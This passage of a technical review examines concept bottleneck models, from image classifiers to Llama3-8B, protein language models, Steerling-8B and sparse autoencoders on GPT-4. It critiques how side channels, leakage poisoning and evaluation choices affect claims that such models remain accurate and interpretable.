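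The harm is smaller than the share of harmful orders suggests. An order counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate point. A rise of 0.0054 corresponds to lowering the probability of the right species from 50% to 49.7%. This is an average over the test images, so the loss may have risen much more for some of them. Some of the harm may also come from the labels. The "true" values are annotations made from single photographs, and these annotations are often wrong, so a correction can replace an accurate prediction with an annotator's mistake.

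The benefit of the corrections was just as small. With the loss on fully corrected concepts, supplying the true values of all 50 attributes lowered the average loss by only 0.0019, equivalent to raising the probability of the right species from 50% to 50.1%. Noisy annotations may limit what the corrections can add, but the result also suggests that these hybrids made little use of their named concepts. A model that answers entirely from its side channel would show no intervention harm, because no correction would change its answer. Researchers therefore need to show that corrections help, as well as that they are safe.

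Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid with 22 concepts did improve clearly when its concepts were corrected. It used majority-vote labels, so each correction supplied part of the code for the species. The two studies also used different backbones and different weights for the loss on corrected concepts, so the labels may not be the only reason their results differ.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

A person's help would be most valuable when an image is hard for the model but not for the person, such as a noisy X-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested this by adding random specks to photographs. Once all the concepts had their true values, ordinary bottlenecks were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, with 89.3% accuracy on both for CIFAR-10. This is because the label predictor receives only the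 corrected values, which are the same for both versions of an image.

Concept embedding models and hybrids did not recover in this way. Even after a user corrects every concept, the models' vectors or unnamed units still come from the noisy image. The label predictor then receives values unlike any it was trained on, and these can outweigh the correct concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. On familiar images, the vectors or units supply information missing from the concepts, but on unfamiliar images that information is misleading and the user cannot correct it.

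They propose, as a minimum standard, that a corrected model should be at least as accurate on any set of images as the best predictor that uses only the concepts a person has corrected. Plotting this predictor's accuracy alongside the intervention curve shows whether the rest of the model raises or lowers accuracy.

Their own design, MixCEM, gives each concept two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and adds a contribution from the image:

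$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar c_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

The vectors $\bar c_i^{\pm}$ are the same for every image, and $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ carries the leaked information. H is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits. If the model gives a concept a 90% probability, H is 0.47 and the image's contribution counts at about half strength. At 50%, H is 1 and the contribution disappears. This scaling helps because concept predictions tend to be less certain for noisy images.

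On noisy animal photographs with 9 of the 85 concepts, MixCEM improved accuracy by up to about 48% over concept embedding models when concepts were corrected. It met the minimum standard in most tests. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 and part of the curve for celebrity faces, where the concept labels are unreliable. On clean images without corrections, it was at most about two points less accurate than the best competing design.

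The remedy is only partial. Even with all nine animal concepts corrected, MixCEM's accuracy fell from 98.0% on clean photographs to 83.7% on noisy ones. The remedy also requires a person to identify the concepts in the image, so it helps less when the image is too distorted even for an expert.

### Usefulness and transparency

Defenders of leakage have a strong case that it is useful on familiar images. With 22 bird concepts, the leaky hybrid is far more accurate than the strict model and still improves when someone corrects its concepts. The average harm Verghese and colleagues measured on the birds is too small to outweigh that difference. Leakage poisoning is a more serious objection because it appears in the situations where people are most likely to step in.

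The evidence on transparency is much weaker. A strict model's answer follows entirely from its concept scores, even when it is wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concepts prevent even a strict model from fully explaining its predictions, but this is true only of the correct answer, which may depend on something outside the list. The leaky hybrid's answer depends partly on 500 unnamed units, and correcting its concepts doesn't show what those units contribute.

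Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that critics must define "interpretable" before anyone can test their claim that leakage makes a model less interpretable. Debot and Marra's notion of representation interpretability makes the claim testable. The side-channel score measures how far a hybrid departs from that standard, but the overlap between the hybrid's largest weights and a strict model's does not.

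Repeating the intervention test with the side channel disconnected would separate the two issues. If the hybrid's corrected accuracy then falls to or below the level achievable with the 22 true concepts, the drop is the part of its performance that those concepts cannot explain.

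## Applying the checks to large language models

A large language model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With its side channel disconnected, it would have to predict every token from its named concepts alone. The concept "sport" makes "goal" more likely than "dividend", but it can't determine whether "The match ended in a" should continue with "draw" or "defeat".

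Labelling an article with one of four topics provides at most 2 bits of information, which are the same for every token in the article. Meta's Llama 3 selects each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, which can take up to 17 bits. No fixed list of concepts covers everything a model may need to write, so designers add an unlabelled part to carry the remaining information. A claim that the model matches a standard model's accuracy then depends on how much of the prediction passes through the unlabelled part.

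### Classifying texts with a fixed list

A concept bottleneck model can sort texts into a few classes without an unlabelled part. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A second model rated how similar each training text was to each concept. The researchers then trained the language model RoBERTa to reproduce these ratings and added a sparse linear layer that predicts the class from 208 to 476 concepts.

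Before training, they also corrected the ratings by setting a concept's rating to zero if ChatGPT had listed that concept for a different class from the text's own. The table shows accuracy with and without this correction.

| Task | Classes | Bottleneck, uncorrected ratings | Bottleneck, corrected ratings | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
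| Yelp reviews | 2 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics (AGnews) | 4 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Without the correction, the bottleneck is 4.5 to 5 points behind on three of the four tasks. The correction closes almost the whole gap, but it uses the class label to do so. For example, one Yelp reviewer praised the lobster tails but complained about the price. If a review like this is labelled negative, the correction sets "amazing flavors" to zero, so the encoder learns something closer to "amazing flavors in a positive review". De Santis and colleagues used phrases such as "bird pizza" to expose the same kind of flaw in the image model VLG-CBM. The same test would be easy to run here, but Sun and colleagues don't report one.

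The baseline also needs checking. With Gemma2-2B, the bottleneck reached 98.6% on the Yelp reviews, while the fine-tuned network reached only 96.3%. The fine-tuned network did worse than the much smaller RoBERTa, so its training settings may have been poor.

To check the concepts' meaning, the researchers asked people whether the texts that scored highest for a concept matched its name. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for a bottleneck whose concept labels came from a language model and covered only 1,000 texts per task. Some names are still more specific than what the scores measure. Of the five film reviews that scored highest for "great chemistry between actors", one calls Maggie Gyllenhaal "a delight" and another praises Salma Hayek as Frida, but neither mentions a co-star.

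In another test, switching off "overpriced" changed the prediction for 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about high prices. This is good evidence that the score responds to price, though the other 21% suggest that it also responds to something else, unless the second model missed some complaints.

### Generating text with unnamed units

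For text generation, Sun and colleagues built a bottleneck into Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The concepts are the classes of the four datasets, so the news model's concepts are world, sport, business and technology. A layer of unnamed units runs alongside the concepts, and a linear layer combines both to score every possible next token.

The unnamed units could easily make the concepts redundant. To discourage this, the researchers used adversarial training, in which two parts of a system are trained toward opposing goals. A linear classifier learns to predict the topic from the unnamed units, while the units learn to make it give every topic the same probability. If the classifier can do no better than equal probabilities, the units seem to contain no information about the topic.

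But a linear classifier can miss information that the model still uses. Suppose there are two topics and two unnamed units, u₁ and u₂, each either 1 or −1. The output layer scores "goal" as u₁ + u₂, "match" as −u₁ − u₂, "profit" as u₁ − u₂, and "bank" as u₂ − u₁.

| u₁ | u₂ | Topic | Highest-scoring word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | sport | goal |
| −1 | −1 | sport | match |
| 1 | −1 | business | profit |
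| −1 | 1 | business | bank |

If the four cases are equally common, a linear classifier minimizes its training loss by giving each topic a probability of 50%. The units therefore pass the check perfectly, even though they determine the topic of every word without the named concepts. There is no evidence that the trained models do this, but the adversarial training doesn't rule it out.

To test control, the researchers set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, then checked whether the model wrote about the chosen class. They also measured perplexity, which expresses uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to 3 bits per token.

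| Dataset | Steering succeeds | Without adversarial training | Random class | Perplexity, bottleneck | Perplexity, fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82% | 57% | 50% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 95% | 69% | 50% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News topics | 85% | 52% | 25% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 76% | 21% | 7% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training clearly makes the concepts more effective. However, like Espinosa Zarlenga's intervention tests, this test measures the effect of setting a concept by hand and doesn't show how much the concept contributes in ordinary use.

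The perplexity figures are weak evidence that the bottleneck model matches the baseline. On the Yelp reviews, its perplexity is nearly twice the baseline's, a difference of almost one bit per token. Sun and colleagues consider such differences unimportant because text that isn't fluent can reach a perplexity of about 500. That is a reasonable standard for fluency, but the figures don't measure how well the bottleneck model predicts text that people wrote. They measure how predictable its generated text is to the original Llama3-8B, so a model that kept repeating common phrases could score very well.

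Sun and colleagues also report that the bottleneck classifies text about as accurately as a fine-tuned Llama3-8B. Four or fourteen concepts can be enough for that task. They don't report what share of the prediction comes from the concepts when the model generates text, or give results with the unnamed units switched off. *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that these models are task-specific. A news model with four topics, for example, has no concept for politeness or medical advice.

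### Proteins and the limits of one shared description

A concept bottleneck is more likely to work in protein models, because biochemists already have names for many of the properties they care about. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden positions in the chain. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained bottleneck versions of these models with 718 concepts and between 24 million and 3 billion parameters. Fourteen of the concepts, such as electric charge, can be calculated from the chain. The others come from databases and describe, for example, the protein's function or the organism it comes from.

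The models also have an unlabelled part, which the researchers call the "unknown" embedding. The table compares perplexity on 10,000 antibodies.

| Model | 24 million | 150 million | 650 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| LBSTER, no concepts | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| ESM2, no concepts | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| Given concepts as input | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
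| Given concepts as input, also trained to predict them | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |

The bottleneck does better than ESM2 at every size they share, but ESM2 and LBSTER came from other projects with their own training. The two models in the bottom rows are the closest match because they used the same training data as the bottleneck. At 150 million parameters, both have lower perplexity than the bottleneck, though they also received the true values of the calculable concepts during the test. None of these comparisons isolates how much the bottleneck hurts performance, which would require a model with the same data and architecture but no concepts.

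The design limits what the concepts can contribute. The model computes one set of concept scores for the whole protein and uses it at every hidden position, so only the unlabelled part differs from one position to the next. Without that part, the linear output layer would make the same prediction at every position. For a protein that used all 20 amino acids equally often, the perplexity would then be at least 20, compared with about 2.5 for the largest models. Ismail and colleagues don't report testing the model without the unlabelled part, but they expect that its performance would drop unacceptably.

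They do try to keep concept information out of the unlabelled part by training its vector to be perpendicular to the concept vector. But perpendicular vectors can still carry the same information. If the concept vector is (c, 0) and the unlabelled vector is (0, c), the two are always perpendicular, yet both contain all of c. The researchers acknowledge that some concept information can remain.

Even so, interventions worked well for the 14 calculable concepts. The researchers hid 5% of a protein's amino acids, set a concept to a high or low value, and had the model fill the gaps. The property moved in the intended direction almost every time, and about three times as far as in the models that receive concepts as input. Choosing which positions to hide doubled the effect compared with hiding them at random, which explains part of the advantage over the simplest of those models.

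This success is possible even if the concepts play only a small role in ordinary predictions. Aromaticity, for example, is the share of three amino acids in the chain. A concept can raise it by making those three more likely at every hidden position, while the unlabelled part handles everything specific to each position.

The readable output layer helps developers find faults. In one deliberately damaged model, changing the aromaticity concept had no effect. A developer could have seen the problem from the weights alone, because those from aromaticity to the amino acids were all close to zero.

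### Steerling's labelled and discovered concepts

Three researchers at Guide Labs, two of whom had worked on the protein models, applied the idea to general text. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, place a concept module just before a language model's output layer. An ordinary model would pass its hidden state h, the list of numbers that it computes for a token, directly to that layer. The module replaces it with

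$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u$$

Each labelled concept has its own vector, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors weighted by how strongly each concept is active. The second term, û, is the same kind of sum over concepts that the model learns without labels.

Training pushes û toward h − k, where k is the sum for the true concept labels. If the model predicts the labelled concepts correctly and û reaches its target, then

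$$\bar h = k + (h - k) = h$$

The output layer now receives the same input as in an ordinary model, whatever the labelled concepts are. The residual in a post-hoc bottleneck could make up for any choice of concepts by the same arithmetic. A further penalty discourages correlations between k̂ and û to keep the unlabelled concepts from repeating the labelled ones, but it doesn't limit how much the prediction depends on û.

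The comparison with ordinary models is well designed. The researchers trained two kinds of language model at three sizes, with and without the concept module, using the same backbone and data. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same with and without the module throughout training. They describe the module's effect on loss or error, for a given amount of computing, as "a modest constant penalty".

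A small penalty in loss can take a lot of extra compute to make up. Suppose loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. A model whose loss is 1% higher then needs 1.01²⁰ = 1.22 times as much compute to match a model without the penalty, and one whose loss is 3% higher needs 1.8 times as much. The penalty is easier to judge when stated as extra compute than when shown as two nearly overlapping curves.

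The finished model is Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of text. It's a diffusion model, which fills in blanks across a passage instead of writing strictly from left to right. It has about 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 discovered ones, and a residual for whatever the concepts don't capture. Guide Labs reports that it outperforms LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on average over seven benchmarks while using less training compute. Those two models date from 2023 and had different training data, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much the concepts reduce accuracy.

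Of these three teams, only Guide Labs reports the concepts' share of the prediction and disconnects part of the side channel. More than 84% of the contribution to each token's score comes from the concept module, and removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

The 84% figure combines labelled and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much the labelled ones contribute. A large contribution can also have little influence on which token wins. Suppose two candidate tokens each get 10 points from the concepts, and the residual adds 1.9 to one of them. The concepts supply 84% of the winner's score, but the residual determines which token wins by raising that token's probability from 50% to 87%.

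Removing the residual is more informative because it shows whether answers change, but it leaves the discovered concepts connected. These outnumber the labelled concepts three to one, and nobody chose their meaning in advance. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* shows a sample of 50, about one in 2,000. If people can reliably recognise and name the rest, the model has far more usable concepts than the labelled ones. Otherwise, the discovered concepts that people can't identify form a second side channel.

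### What Steerling's labels can guarantee

Steerling detects labelled concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, meaning that a passage with a concept scores higher than a passage without it 96.2% of the time. That is less impressive for rare concepts, and with 33,000 on the list, most must be rare. If one passage in 1,000 has a concept, an average of 38 of the other 999 will score higher.

The labels also leave open where in a passage a concept should be active. They apply to whole chunks of text, and the model combines its scores for the individual tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

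$$P = 1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$$

In a chunk of 20 tokens, scoring every token 0.1 gives P = 0.88, and so does scoring a single comma 0.88 and every other token zero. Both fit the label "legal" equally well, although neither picks out the legal terms. The token-level explanations depend on these scores, so someone would have to check the scores against labels for individual words.

Training with random labels would be another useful control, because models of this size typically have hidden states of about 4,000 numbers, and 33,000 concept vectors are more than enough to span that space. Neither of Guide Labs' reports on the model's design and performance includes results for a version trained with shuffled or meaningless labels.

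A commenter in a forum discussion of the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, worried that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Because the output layer is linear, changing an active concept does change the token scores, which resolves part of this objection. But the concept may have this effect without meaning what its label suggests.

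### Sparse autoencoders as a bottleneck added afterwards

Most language models have no concept module, but researchers can add a bottleneck to a finished model with a sparse autoencoder, like the ones De Santis and colleagues used for images. It rebuilds the activity of one layer, h, from a few active features. The rebuilt version, ĥ, is never exact, so there is a remainder e:

$$h = \hat h + e$$

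Replacing h with ĥ and running the rest of the model shows what the model can do with the features alone. Adding the remainder e back restores the original model exactly, so e is a side channel, and leaving it out disconnects it.

Reconstruction error alone doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) divides the squared error by the error from always predicting the layer's average activity, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than predicting the average. But as with Kůr and colleagues' bound, the effect on the output also depends on how sensitive the later layers are to what the reconstruction leaves out.

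The increase in the model's prediction loss is more useful, and researchers can convert it into training compute by estimating how little compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using a layer five sixths of the way through the network and a dictionary of 16 million features. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about 10% of its compute. If loss again falls with compute to the power −0.05, a tenfold reduction in compute raises loss by only 12%. A reconstruction could therefore preserve most of a model's performance by ordinary standards and still lose a large part of what the model gained from training.

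This is the performance lost by replacing one layer of a model that newer ones surpassed long ago, so it is a historical reference point, not an estimate for current systems. The replacement also leaves all the computation before that layer unexplained.

The remainder can contain patterns too rare to have a feature in the dictionary. It can also contain patterns that have a feature the autoencoder doesn't use, because only a limited number of features can be active at once. If a passage contains 40 patterns and the limit is 32, at least eight end up in the remainder, however large the dictionary is. The remainder can also include errors in the strength of active features, or structure that doesn't divide into separate features. A larger dictionary helps mainly with the rare patterns.

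Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the features are the right ones. Guide Labs points out that a model's activity can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, with no ground truth to choose between them. For example, the activity (3, 1) equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) and 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). Both versions use two features and leave no remainder, but their features could need quite different names. Guide Labs is criticising methods that analyse models after training, but the problem also applies to Steerling's discovered concepts, since no labels determine what they should be.

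### Testing the names of the features

A reconstruction uses the features' numerical strengths, not their names. A person or a language model usually names each feature later, after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A name can fit all of those texts and still be inaccurate. Suppose a feature called "legal text" is active in 1,000 passages, and 900 of them are legal, so the name looks 90% accurate. If another 9,000 legal passages don't activate the feature, it detects only about 9% of legal text, and a better name might be "rental contracts".

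How features are named can greatly affect accuracy. De Santis and colleagues' ImageNet model, for example, became much less accurate when a weaker model named and marked the features.

The equivalent test for a language model would be to predict each feature's strength from its name and the text, put those predictions into the reconstruction, and measure the loss again. OpenAI's 10% figure covers only the increase in loss from the original model to the reconstruction, which is due to the features themselves. Any further increase in this test would be due to relying on their names.

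### Which claims survive without the unlabelled part

The systems differ in what lacks a human label and in whether anyone has removed it.

| System | Part without human labels | Result of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B bottleneck (Sun and colleagues) | Unnamed units | Not reported |
| Protein models (Ismail and colleagues) | "Unknown" embedding | Not reported; researchers expect an unacceptable loss |
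| Steerling-8B (Guide Labs) | Discovered concepts and residual | Small effect on several benchmarks, with only the residual removed |
| Sparse autoencoder on GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Remainder, and features until someone names them | Loss of a model with about 10% of the compute, with only the remainder removed |

None of these results shows that a model can match an unrestricted one using only concepts that people defined in advance. Steerling is the best candidate for a direct test, because it adds its components' contributions together and Guide Labs has released the weights. Other researchers could run the full model, then run it without the residual, and then with only the labelled concepts.

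They should also measure the loss on ordinary text, because benchmarks can miss much of the damage. Two of the five benchmarks in Guide Labs' matched comparison, PIQA and WinoGrande, offer only two answers per question. Choosing between two answers takes at most one bit of information, so a model could lose much of its ability to write and still choose correctly.

If accuracy drops sharply with the labelled concepts alone, part of the drop may occur because the output layer never learned to work without the other parts. Retraining only that layer on the labelled concepts would give a fairer estimate of how much accuracy they can support. If the model still fell far behind, its parity would depend on the discovered concepts, and the next step would be to test how many of them people can name correctly.
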